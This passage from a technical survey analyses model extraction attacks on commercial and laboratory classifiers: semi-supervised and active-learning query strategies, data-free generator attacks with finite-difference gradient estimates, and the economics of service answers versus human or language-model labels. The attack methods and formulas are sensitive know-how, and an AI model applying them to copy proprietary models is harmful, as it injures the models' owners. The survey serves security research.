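On these platforms, Liang and colleagues found little difference between most of the architectures they tried for the copy, though they could not see the targets' architectures. This did not match earlier studies, which had reported that giving the copy the target's architecture could raise fidelity by 10 to 30%, and that more complex copies did better. GoogLeNet, with 6.7 million parameters, did about as well as much larger networks. Only AlexNet, a design from 2012, fell far behind, and a more advanced vision transformer was hard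 to train on so little data.

Pretraining mattered more, though mainly for text. When the attacker used the language model XLNet to build a copy of Amazon's sentiment model, fidelity rose from 36.4% with random starting weights to 84.5% with pretrained ones. Pretraining brought only small gains for faces, perhaps because the attacker already had thousands of real faces to learn from.

A failed attempt to copy a model is weak evidence that the service is secure, because whether an attack appears to succeed can depend even on the training algorithm. Liang and colleagues used the pretrained language model RoBERTa to copy Amazon's sentiment model, and obtained 42.9% fidelity with standard stochastic gradient descent and 81.2% with a newer optimiser called Lion.

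Liang and colleagues studied how the risk had changed over four years, using a record of more than 1.7 million queries to the leading platforms from 2020 to 2022. They report that updates to the providers' models affected how well the attacks worked. They also saw signs that providers may not have invested much in protecting their models. The services were still highly vulnerable in 2023, seven years after Tramèr and colleagues had warned the industry.

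### Getting more from few answers

An attacker may have far more unlabelled inputs than they can submit as queries. With semi-supervised learning, the copy learns from the inputs the service has answered and from the structure of the unanswered ones. Jagielski and colleagues tested MixMatch, in which the copy predicts labels for the unanswered images and trains on blended images with labels blended to match.

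With 250 queries, a MixMatch copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.0% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 53.4% with the same number of queries and only 86.5% with 4,000. For a model that reads house numbers in street photographs, a MixMatch copy reached 95.8% with 250 queries, close to the target's 97.4%. The target had learned from 73,257 labelled images, about 293 times the number of queries.

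However, the attacker in this experiment had all of the target's training images and lacked only their labels. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that much of the success reported for extraction comes from the data that researchers give the attacker, and that studies should test attackers with almost no such data. This seems a fair criticism of the 250-query result, which shows that withholding labels did little to stop an attacker who already had the right images, but not how hard those images would be to collect.

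Liang and colleagues found much smaller gains on commercial platforms. With 256 queries to Microsoft's expression service, MixMatch raised fidelity from 68.9% to 70.3%. On Amazon's service, with another dataset, fidelity rose from 41.4% to 49.7%. They suggest that commercial models are more complex and were trained on far more data than the laboratory targets. However, they describe the earlier CIFAR-10 target as a one-layer network when it was a deep one, so the difference in complexity is smaller than they imply. They also paired each batch of answered images with an equally large batch of unanswered ones, which may have limited MixMatch's gains.

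Jagielski and colleagues also attacked a much larger target, the classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. The target placed the correct class among its top five for 97.2% of ImageNet test images. The attacker queried it with 130,000 ImageNet pictures, a tenth of ImageNet's training set. The larger of two copies trained on the target's scores reached 84.8% on the same measure, compared with 83.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet's human labels. The attacker then also used the pictures it had not sent to the target, rotating each one and training the copy to predict the rotation. This raised the copy's accuracy to 86.2%.

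When the attacker queried all 1.3 million pictures, the copy reached 94.3%, compared with 93.7% when trained on human labels. Training on the target's answers therefore worked slightly better than training on human labels, but the copy did not learn everything the target had learned from a billion images. Returning only the top five scores instead of all 1,000 made almost no difference, so the top-few answers common in commercial services offered no protection against this attack.

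### Choosing which inputs to send

Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat model extraction as a form of active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Learning a halfspace with $d$ features to within an error $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\epsilon$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the examples are chosen at random. Under suitable assumptions about the data, an active learner can come close to the minimum of about $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. With one feature and an error of one in 1,000, random selection needs roughly 1,000 labels and active learning roughly 10. For kernel support vector machines, which draw curved boundaries, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' selection method improved query efficiency by a factor of 5 to 224 over earlier attacks.

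These savings do not carry over well to deep networks. A learner that knows the boundary is flat can rule out half of the remaining possibilities with one well-chosen query. An image classifier's boundary is not nearly as simple, and an attacker who relies on a collection of photographs can query only the photographs in it.

Orekondy and colleagues let their attack learn which kinds of picture to send. They grouped the photographs into categories $z$, gave each a preference $H(z)$ and chose categories with high preferences more often. After each query, the attack updated the preference for the chosen category:

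$$H_{t+1}(z_t) = H_t(z_t) + \alpha\,(r_t - \bar{r}_t)\,(1 - \pi_t(z_t))$$

Here $r_t$ is a reward, $\bar{r}_t$ its recent average, $\pi_t(z_t)$ the probability of choosing the category, and $\alpha$ the step size. The reward was higher when the target answered confidently, when its answers covered different classes, and when the copy's answer differed from the target's. Choosing categories this way improved efficiency in only some settings. It relied on ImageNet's existing category labels, although Orekondy and colleagues note that automatic grouping could replace them.

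*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports high agreement with the target after querying only 10 to 30% of the available public data, selected by active learning. That fraction alone does not show how much the selection helped, since random queries also bring diminishing returns. Liang and colleagues compared random choice with a method that picks inputs spread widely across the copy's internal features. With 1,024 queries to Microsoft's expression service, the method gave a fidelity of 76.5%, against 76.7% for random choice. With 8,192 queries, it gave 84.0%, against 83.2%. On a second set of faces, the method did worse than random choice at every number of queries tested.

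Liang and colleagues advise against active learning for real attacks and offer a plausible reason why it helps little. Early on, the copy is too poor to use for picking informative inputs, and by the time it is good enough, the attacker has used up most of the budget. Krishna and colleagues also had little success searching for informative text queries.

Another strategy is to alter images until the copy is unsure of them, then send them to the service. Earlier work had reported large benefits. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the strategy raised fidelity to Amazon's model by about 5.6 points on one dataset, had mixed effects on another, and often did worse than choosing images at random against Face++. They conclude that it consistently improves agreement on adversarial examples, but several of their own measurements show the opposite.

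### How closely a trained copy can match

More queries and better training bring the copy closer to the target, but randomness in training limits how close it can get. A network starts with random weights and sees its training examples in a random order, and both affect how it classifies borderline inputs. Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect on their clothing-image classifier by giving the attacker the target's own training images, starting weights and order of examples. The copy still agreed with the target on only 93.7% of ordinary test images and 73.6% of adversarial examples, because calculations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable.

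The limit depends on the task. The same researchers' copy of the house-number model reached 97.6% fidelity with 4,000 queries, probably because that task has fewer borderline cases. Agreement is much lower on strange inputs. The question-answering copies that Krishna and colleagues trained on Wikipedia queries scored an F1 of 59.2 against the target on new queries of the same kind. Independently trained models scored not much lower against each other, at 53.0, so the copies had learned the task but little about how this particular target handled nonsense.

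Copying also faces a theoretical obstacle. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof by Das and colleagues that any method that learns only from noisy averages over its data needs exponentially more examples as depth increases to match a deep network with random weights. Standard gradient-based training is such a method. Trained networks are more regular than random ones, which is why copying works at all, but an attacker who wants exact agreement has to analyse individual answers instead of averaging over them.

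## Copying a model with no real inputs at all

Even unlabelled inputs can be hard to find if they have to resemble the target model's training data. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) tested how close the resemblance must be by copying a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.5% test accuracy. Querying it with CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs in 100 other classes, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Pictures of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. An owner with rare training data, such as medical scans, might therefore hope that outsiders have no suitable inputs.

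An attacker can always send random noise, and for some easy tasks this is enough. Truong and colleagues used it to copy a house-number classifier with over 84% accuracy. Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020) tried noise on CIFAR-10 in *MAZE*, and their copy classified 10.0% of images correctly, no better than guessing among ten classes. Data-free extraction replaces the noise with inputs from a generator, which learns from the target's answers which inputs are useful to send.

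### A contest between two networks

The generator $\gamma$ turns a list of random numbers $v$ into an input $\gamma(v)$, here a small image. The attacker sends the image to the target, runs the copy on the same image, and measures the disagreement $L$ between the two answers. Training changes the copy to reduce the disagreement and changes the generator to increase it. With $F$ and $G$ for the full outputs of target and copy, the objective is

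$$\min_{G}\;\max_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[L\big(F(\gamma(v)),\,G(\gamma(v))\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_v$ is the average over the random numbers. The two networks take turns. Once the copy matches the target on one kind of image, those images no longer produce disagreement, and the generator has to find others. Nothing in the objective requires the images to look like anything in the training data.

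The choice of $L$ has a large effect on the copy's accuracy. Kariyappa and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of scores differ. Truong and colleagues found that this measure gives the generator less and less to learn from as the copy improves. They instead summed the absolute differences between the two models' logits, which raised the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.7% to 88.1%.

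Most services return scores but not logits. The softmax formula implies that $\ln s_i = z_i - c$, where $c$ is the same for every class. In the classifiers examined, the logits averaged almost exactly zero, so an attacker can recover them by taking the logarithms of the scores and subtracting their mean. Without this correction, the copy reached only 73.2%.

### Estimating a gradient through the target

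Networks learn from gradients. The gradient of $L$ gives the rate at which the disagreement changes as each parameter changes. The attacker can compute it exactly for the copy, because the target's answer does not depend on the copy's parameters. The generator is harder to train. Changing its parameters $\theta$ changes the image $x$, and this changes both models' answers. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

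The second factor involves only the generator. The first depends on how the target responds to small changes in the image, and calculating it exactly would require the target's parameters.

Both teams estimate the first factor by finite differences. The attacker moves the image a small step $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u$, queries the target again and sees how much the disagreement has changed. With $m$ directions, the estimate is

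$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image, 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker could apply the same method directly to the generator's parameters, but there are millions of those, and a useful estimate would take far more queries.

Each image that trains the generator costs $m+1$ queries, while each image that trains the copy costs one. If a round has $N_G$ generator steps and $N_C$ copy steps, with $B$ images per step, it costs

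$$B\,\big(N_G(m+1) + N_C\big)$$

queries. Kariyappa and colleagues used $B=128$, $N_G=1$, $N_C=5$ and $m=10$, so a round took 2,048 queries, of which only 640 trained the copy. Truong and colleagues set $m$ to 1, and five of every seven queries trained the copy.

A single random direction gives a very rough estimate of the gradient, because in 3,072 dimensions it is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.014. But the second query still shows whether to move forwards or backwards along that direction. When Truong and colleagues reversed that choice at random half the time, the copy's accuracy never exceeded 20%. With the correct choice, the copy reached 85% after about 10 million queries, whereas using ten directions took 20 million.

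Kariyappa and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where using fewer than ten directions made the copy worse. They also ran their attack with the exact gradient, which a real attacker could not have. The exact gradient improved accuracy by 3.8% on average at smaller query budgets and made a negligible difference at 30 million queries. Estimating the gradient therefore takes many queries but does little to limit the final copy's accuracy.

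### What millions of queries achieved

DFME, the attack by Truong and colleagues, produced a copy with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using 20 million queries, and 89.9% using 30 million. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images, so 20 million queries is more than 300 per image, and the attack saves money only if a query is far cheaper than a human label. The house-number classifier was easier to copy, with two million queries giving 95.2% accuracy, one percentage point below the target model.

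MAZE, the attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, used 30 million queries per target. The copy reached 89.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the target had 92.3%, and 88.3% on a dataset of 43 types of German traffic sign, where the target had 97.4%. MAZE also retrains the copy on stored answers so that it does not forget earlier images. This requires no new queries and improved accuracy by 7.3% on average.

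Other researchers have struggled to repeat these results. Truong and colleagues rebuilt MAZE from its description, because its developers declined to share their code, and got no more than 45.6% on CIFAR-10. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) ran DFME with 30 million queries and got only 59.1%. Truong and colleagues had warned that accuracy can be sensitive to the attack's settings, and that their query counts exclude the queries used to find good settings. The published accuracies are probably closer to best cases than to what an attacker could expect on a first attempt.

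In *DaST*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a similar contest to train a substitute model for preparing adversarial examples. They were concerned that an unconstrained generator would produce images from only a few classes, so they gave theirs a separate branch for each class and penalised it when an image from one branch got another class's label. Computing the exact gradient of this penalty would again require the target's parameters, so they approximated it using the copy, which comes to resemble the target during training.

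On handwritten digits, one standard attack prepared on the DaST copy fooled the target 96.4% of the time when the copy was built from the service's scores, but 64.6% when it was built from labels alone. The same attack prepared on an ordinary network trained on real digits succeeded 85.7% of the time.

### When the service returns only labels

Finite differences fail against a label-only service. A step of 0.001 almost never changes the target's label, so any change in the disagreement comes from the copy's scores, which the attacker could have computed without a query. The copy also learns nothing about a class until the generator happens to produce an example of it.

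Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, removed the target from the generator's training altogether. In their attack, DFMS-HL, the generator learns to make images that the copy spreads evenly over the classes. If $\alpha_j$ is the copy's average score for class $j$ over a batch of images, the generator minimises

$$\sum_{j} \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

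which is smallest when every class is equally common. A third network, the discriminator, compares the generated images with a collection of proxy images and penalises the generator when they look different. The proxies were photographs from 10 or 40 classes of CIFAR-100 that do not occur in CIFAR-10 or, in another version, computer-drawn shapes on plain backgrounds.

This attack used about 8 million queries on CIFAR-10, while an earlier label-only method used 4 billion. Sanyal and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of MAZE and DFME, which both need scores.

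DisGUIDE, published by Rosenthal and colleagues in 2023, uses no proxy images and trains more than one copy of the target. Its generator is trained to produce images on which the copies disagree. If two copies label an image differently, at least one of them disagrees with the target, so querying the target on that image always reveals an error to correct. The generator can find these images without querying the target, which leaves the whole query budget for training the copies. However, the generator is not rewarded for producing images on which all the copies make the same mistake, so the method can miss those errors.

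In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE reached 81.8% accuracy with 10 million label-only queries, well above DFME, which used scores and three times as many queries. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) also reports copying a target's resistance to adversarial examples from labels alone, without natural images.

### Attempts to use fewer queries

The copy's accuracy on real images can swing widely during these attacks because the generator keeps changing. When Nguyen and colleagues ran DisGUIDE, the copy in one run had 51.4% accuracy after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. An attacker without real images cannot tell which copy is better.

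Their own method, MetaDFME, keeps one slowly changing generator. In each round, it makes a temporary version, adapts this in two steps to the current copies' disagreements, and uses it to produce the queries. The permanent generator then moves part of the way towards the temporary one:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(\hat{\theta} - \theta)$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ denotes the temporary generator's parameters and $\eta$ is the step size. The permanent generator thus keeps what successive rounds have in common.

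With 10 million labels and no images to start from, MetaDFME reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 3.4 points more than DisGUIDE. Its lead averaged 2.0 points over the last quarter of the queries. The lead was larger early on, and MetaDFME reached about 75% after 2 million queries. It therefore saves the most queries for an attacker who will accept a mediocre copy.

Using a ready-made image generator reduces the number of queries much further. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, used Stable Diffusion, a public model that produces pictures from written descriptions. They asked it for photos of each class by name, made 200,000 pictures per dataset, and trained the copy on them with the requested class as the label. They then sent a small selection of the pictures to the target and trained the copy further on the labels it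 returned. On CIFAR-10, the copy reached 81.5% accuracy with 5,000 queries, against 93.9% for the target. (Their text also mentions 87% for 5,000 queries, but their tables support the lower figure.) MAZE, DFME and DisGUIDE reached only 10% to 13% with the same number of queries, probably because they must first train a generator from scratch.

The copy classified 80.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly before the attacker made any queries. Querying the target 5,000 times added only about one point, so this is hardly model extraction. Stable Diffusion had supplied the labelled data, because the attacker names a class and receives an image of it, the reverse of what a labelling oracle does. The target contributed more on harder tasks and with larger query budgets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 45.5% without queries to 60.5% with 150,000.

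*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) also uses Stable Diffusion, but lets the target's answers guide it. Stable Diffusion builds each picture from a compressed representation of 16,384 numbers. DiMEx searches the space of these representations for pictures on which the target's scores are spread most evenly over the classes, which suggests that they lie near a boundary. It then queries the target with slight variations of each one. On CIFAR-10, the copy's fidelity was 41.5% after 2,000 label-only queries, 68.9% after 10,000 and 83.1% after 100,000. When the target returned scores, fidelity at the same query counts was 58.3%, 79.4% and 88.5%.

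These results should be treated with caution for two reasons. First, a label alone does not reveal how evenly the scores are spread, so it is unclear what guided the search in the label-only runs. Second, the comparison with DFME is hard to believe. Thesia and Suthar report that DFME, which was designed for scores, reached 85.2% fidelity on CIFAR-10 from 100,000 labels, slightly better than DiMEx. Truong and colleagues needed about a hundred times as many queries, with scores, to reach 85% accuracy. The targets and measures differ, but probably not enough to explain such a gap.

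### How much data "data-free" attacks use

All these papers describe their attacks as data-free, but the attackers start with quite different resources. The table lists these resources and how researchers used labelled test images other than to measure the final result.

| Attack | Images or pretrained generator | Class names | Further use of labelled test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | none | no | deciding when to stop |
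| MAZE | none | no | comparing settings |
| DFME | none | no | comparing settings |
| DFMS-HL | CIFAR-100 photographs or drawn shapes | no | finding the query budget |
| MetaDFME | none | no | choosing the number of adaptation steps |
| Prompted Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion | yes | comparing stages of pretraining |
| DiMEx | Stable Diffusion | no | unclear |

An attacker who uses a pretrained generator relies indirectly on the pictures and captions it was trained on, just as one who uses a pretrained classifier relies on that classifier's training data. Such an attack is "data-free" only in the sense that the attacker did not collect the data. Drawn shapes are a borderline case. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) argues that an attack using even these is not truly data-free. That seems strict, since anyone can draw shapes without knowing the task, but the generator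 does learn from them that images have edges and flat areas of colour.

Class names are often public, because many services return them as labels. They help only if the generator can produce matching images from them. Stable Diffusion can draw a frog from the word "frog", but it could not draw a manufacturer's "defect type 7" from that name alone.

Every attack in the table also assumes that the attacker knows the input format, such as the size of the images. For a public service this assumes little, since the provider has to tell customers what to send. In experiments, it can hide a real advantage. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that DisGUIDE rescaled the target's training images to the range of values that its generator produces, a step the paper does not mention. They did not rescale the images in their own tests, which may partly explain why DFME did so much worse there than in the original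 study.

Choosing settings by test accuracy is a more serious problem. MetaDFME reached 85.2% with two adaptation steps, but 81.0% with one and 83.2% with five. Nguyen and colleagues chose two based on these results, a comparison a real attacker could not have made. With one step, MetaDFME would have done slightly worse than DisGUIDE. Nguyen and colleagues do report accuracy at the end of the budget rather than at its highest point, which is stricter than DaST's rule of stopping once accuracy and attack success no longer improve.

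The lack of real inputs limits the attacker here more than the lack of labels. An attacker with a hundred unlabelled photographs of the right kind could query the target with them and keep the copy that agreed with it most often. This would easily distinguish a copy with 51% accuracy from one with 74%. Kariyappa and colleagues also tested a version of MAZE that starts with 100 of the target's training images. It needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries and reached 97% to 100% of the target's accuracy. An attacker who can find even a few real inputs therefore has little reason to start without any.

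### Larger images and unfamiliar subjects

Attacks that train a generator without real inputs have succeeded mainly on images of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller, with at most 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, MetaDFME's copy reached 56.4% accuracy, against 77.3% for the target. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test on ImageNet. A typical ImageNet classifier takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR image. In attacks that rely on finite differences, each random direction therefore reveals a much smaller part of the gradient. Kariyappa and colleagues observed that the number of queries needed seems to grow with the size of the input and the difficulty of the task.

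Attacks that use Stable Diffusion go somewhat further. Shi and colleagues copied a classifier that sorts 256-by-256-pixel images into ten ImageNet classes. With 1,000 queries, their copy reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for the target. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, their copy reached 46.0% with 200,000 queries, compared with 64.6% for the target. On 96-by-96-pixel photographs, DiMEx reached 80.8% fidelity after 100,000 labels, about the same as querying with ordinary photographs.

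These datasets show everyday objects, animals, house numbers and traffic signs, which are common in public pictures. None contains medical scans or other specialised images, although Thesia and Suthar say such images are the reason data-free attacks are needed. Evidence from live services is also limited. Zhou and colleagues attacked a model hosted on Microsoft's Azure platform, and the model misclassified 98.35% of their adversarial examples, but its task was to recognise handwritten digits.

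## Whether free labels make copying cheap

Data-free attacks replace labelled images with millions of queries, and each query has a price. The claim that an attacker saves money by using a prediction service as a labelling oracle rests on four premises:

1. Labels are a large part of what a model costs to build.
2. The service's answers cost less than labels from any other source.
3. The attacker has, or can make, inputs for which the answers are informative.
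4. A copy trained on those answers performs about as well as the target model.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Avital Shafran and colleagues, 2024) tests this reasoning most directly. Shafran and colleagues find that the attacker often does not save on both collecting and labelling data, although papers on extraction commonly assume so.

### What people charge for labels

Amazon's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* lists the sums that customers can offer workers on its Mechanical Turk marketplace. These start at 1.2 cents for one worker to classify one image or text, and at 3.6 cents for drawing boxes around objects. Developers often pay several workers to label the same item, which multiplies the cost.

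Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 would cost $2,000 or $2,400, depending on the provider, which is about 3 to 4 cents per image. (Their text attributes the $2,400 to Google, but it is the figure for Amazon.) Labelling simple objects such as frogs and trucks is about as easy as labelling gets. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid 8.3 cents per label for judgements on whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" was singular or plural, at 41 cents per example. Local students were more accurate but cost 69 cents per example.

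Hakimi and colleagues cite a recent survey in which 94% of practitioners called labelling a limiting factor. But a labelling bill of $2,400 would not keep a company out of a market, and labels are only part of a model's cost. Developers must also collect the inputs and train the network, and an attacker has to pay to train the copy too. The first premise is therefore weak for everyday photographs and stronger for large datasets and for tasks that need slow or skilled judgement.

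### The price at which queries save money

Let $c_q$ be the price of a query and $c_\ell$ the price of a label. If the owner bought $n$ labels and the attacker sends $Q$ queries, the attacker spends less than the owner did when

$$Q\,c_q < n\,c_\ell$$

This leaves out the cost of collecting inputs. Shafran and colleagues apply the comparison to CIFAR-10, using the $2,400 figure. A data-free attack that makes 20 million queries, as DFME did, saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012.

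At the $0.0001 that Amazon charged per prediction in 2016, the queries would have cost $2,000, which is $400 less than the human labels. But *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) gives $0.00025 per image as the low end of current prices for commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. At that price, the queries would cost $5,000, about twice as much as the human labels. DFME's copy was also less accurate than its target.

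The same inequality looks far more favourable to an attacker who has in-distribution images. If 3,000 queries are enough, each can cost up to $0.80. But this figure assumes that an attacker can make a good copy from 5% of the data. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, 10% of the CIFAR-10 data gave a copy with 79.21% accuracy, against 95.54% for the target, although 5% was enough for some easier tasks.

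The second problem is that the attacker has a cheaper alternative to buying 60,000 labels. Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the target's scores, on its labels and on the true labels, with nearly equal results. An attacker with 3,000 suitable images could therefore pay people to label them at 4 cents each, for a total of $120. A sensible attacker would not pay 80 cents for an answer when a human annotator could provide a substitute for 4 cents.

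When human labels for the same inputs work equally well, the most an attacker can save is

$$Q\,(c_\ell - c_q)$$

Free labels save an attacker little money when the attack needs few queries. The semi-supervised attack on CIFAR-10 by Jagielski and colleagues worked with only 250 queries, and human labels for 250 images would cost $10. More efficient extraction needs fewer labels, so free labels save less.

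The target's answers have sometimes been more useful than human labels for training a copy, as in the experiments by Correia-Silva and colleagues and, by a smaller margin, in the attack on the classifier trained on a billion Instagram images. Those targets had learned from data that the attacker did not have, and their answers probably passed some of that knowledge to the copy. Such an attacker might reasonably pay more for an answer than for a human label.

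### Finding inputs worth labelling

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran and colleagues gave an attacker half of the CIFAR-10 data, and the attacker's copy reached 92.09% accuracy, more than three percentage points below the target. An attacker who can collect half of a dataset has already done much of the owner's work, and gets from the service only labels that are cheap to buy. The researchers studied image classifiers and MNLI, a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They conclude that access to in-distribution data matters more to the attack's success than the rule for choosing queries.

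This seems to conflict with the successful copies that Orekondy and colleagues made with unrelated photographs. Part of the explanation is that unrelated inputs add less when the attacker already has more data, as Shafran and colleagues found in their experiments. A copy can learn roughly how the target uses its features from a few thousand photographs of anything, but the last few points of accuracy depend on cases near the boundaries between the target's classes, which are rare among unrelated pictures.

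Shafran and colleagues also altered the target model so that its answers to inputs outside its own distribution revealed less about its behaviour on the task. Unrelated queries were then less useful to the attacker. This supports the view that attacks with unrelated inputs depend on how ordinary networks happen to respond to inputs they were never meant to handle.

The experiment is weaker as an argument that services are safe, because it assumes that the provider alters the model's answers, which an ordinary service does not do. The alteration also made the target less accurate for honest customers, so a provider would need a reason to adopt it. The experiment does not show that unrelated queries are any less useful against an unaltered model.

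Taking labels from the target's outputs can save an attacker a good deal of money on text tasks. The Wikipedia queries that Krishna and colleagues used for the same sentence task cost an estimated $388. Buying the same number of labels, 392,702, on Mechanical Turk would cost about $4,700, paying one worker per label the minimum of 1.2 cents. The attacker saves more than $4,300 and needs no task data, but the copy is eight points less accurate than the target.

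The comparison with human labellers also fails for the most artificial inputs, because nobody can say what class a patch of generated noise belongs to or answer a question made of random words. Only the target can supply an answer for these inputs, so an attacker who uses them saves mainly the effort of collecting data. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how hard real inputs are to find. It plainly isn't for photographs of frogs and trucks, which are easy to find.

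### Medical images

Labels remain expensive where only a specialist can supply them, and Shafran and colleagues make an exception for fields such as medicine. Raj, Swaika and colleagues tested this case in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, using a model that classifies gallbladder ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. The model was developed using a dataset of 1,255 images from 218 patients.

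The attacker had no access to those images and received only labels. For queries, Raj and colleagues used 5,000 of the 15,800 frames in a public collection of 64 gallbladder ultrasound videos. At one minute per frame, a radiologist would need about 83 hours to label the 5,000 frames.

They first trained an ordinary copy on the 5,000 answers, then trained a second network on the same answers and the frames they had not sent. The labels for those frames came partly from the first copy and partly from a slowly changing average of the second network's earlier versions. Training used an unsent frame only if the first copy was more than 95% confident about it. The table shows results on the original test set. Sensitivity is the share of malignant cases that the model or doctor flagged, and specificity is the share of other cases left unflagged.

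| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 90.2% | 92.9% | 90.0% | |
| Copy from 5,000 answers | 71.3% | 78.6% | 81.3% | 74.6% |
| Same, with unanswered frames | 77.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 77.0% |
| First radiologist | 70.0% | 70.7% | 87.3% | |
| Second radiologist | 68.3% | 73.2% | 81.1% | |

Raj and colleagues emphasise that their best copy was more accurate than the radiologists, but its seven-point lead may amount to only about nine images, since the percentages fit a test set of 122. The copy also found more cancers partly by raising more false alarms, as its specificity was lower than either radiologist's. It was 13 points less accurate than the model it was supposed to replace.

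That gap is large for a medical product. The attacker had about four times as many labelled images as the original dataset and still got a much worse model. The frames came from only 64 videos, so many were probably near-duplicates, and they came from a different source than the target's images. A lack of varied, suitable scans seems to have limited the copy more than a lack of labels did.

The public videos also came with labels, 32 malignant and 32 not, which Raj and colleagues deliberately ignored. Those labels are coarser than the target's three classes and apply to whole videos, but they were free. Expert labels are expensive to commission, though anyone may be able to use them once they are published. A rival building a cancer detector would want to know how well a model trained on the public labels performs before paying for any queries, but the study does not include that comparison.

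### Labels from language models

The service's answers may no longer be the cheapest labels available, because a developer can now describe a task in a sentence to a general language model and have it label the data. It was safe to assume they were the cheapest when human annotators were the only alternative.

Hakimi and colleagues directly compared labels from crowdworkers with labels from a language model. They collected 277,902 German comments from the TikTok accounts of political parties and used a language model to pick out the 25,974 that concerned immigration. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these. The researchers kept the 1,200 comments that several workers had labelled for evaluation and used the other 3,800 as training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 for $28, about a tenth of a cent each, after a filtering step that cost $6.

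They then trained small classifiers, starting from four different pretrained models, and scored them by macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the rare hostile class as much weight as the common one.

| Starting model | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
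| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

Each GPT-5.2 label was about as useful as a crowdworker's, and the low price made it possible to label far more comments. With three of the four starting models, the larger set of labels produced a better classifier for about a tenth of the money. The crowdworkers also labelled the test set, which should have favoured the classifiers trained on their labels.

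The result depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked in one step whether a comment was anti-immigrant, GPT-5.2 tended to flag anything that combined immigration with a negative tone. Asking separately whether the comment mentioned immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively corrected much of this. Even then, the crowdworkers agreed with only 61% of GPT-5.2's hostile labels, though they often disagreed with one another too. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when wrong, with 11% to 30% of their errors made at above 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels.

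Other models cost less. *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025) gives the price of labelling 1,000 samples as 65 cents with DeepSeek-R1 and under 3 cents with DeepSeek-V3. The next table compares these prices with those of human labels and of the prediction services in the attacks described earlier. The tasks and years differ, so only large price differences mean much.

| Source of the labels | Price per 1,000 |
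|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, singular or plural "they" | $410 |
| Crowdworkers, hostile comments | $83 |
| Labelling services, CIFAR-10 images | $33 to $40 |
| One Mechanical Turk worker, minimum price | $12 |
| GPT-5.2, hostile comments | $1.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.65 |
| Vision-language models, lowest price | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $0.03 |
| Target model: Google's text services, 2019 | about $1 |
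| Target model: Amazon's prediction service, 2016 | $0.10 |

A target model's answers are still 10 to several hundred times cheaper than human labels, but they cost about the same as labels from a language model. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* cautions that a language model's fee doesn't reflect its true cost, which includes energy and other resources. The true cost matters to society, but someone choosing between two services compares the fees.

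### Labels from public image models

Similar work has been done with images. Griffin, Gangwar and Sela (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, used public vision-language models to label pictures, then trained small, fast detectors on them to find and name objects. The paper used no human labels and reports competitive performance on several datasets at much lower cost. *No Labels Needed* (Todescato and Carbonera, 2025) describes a method that builds an image classifier from the class names, a vision-language model and a second pretrained network.

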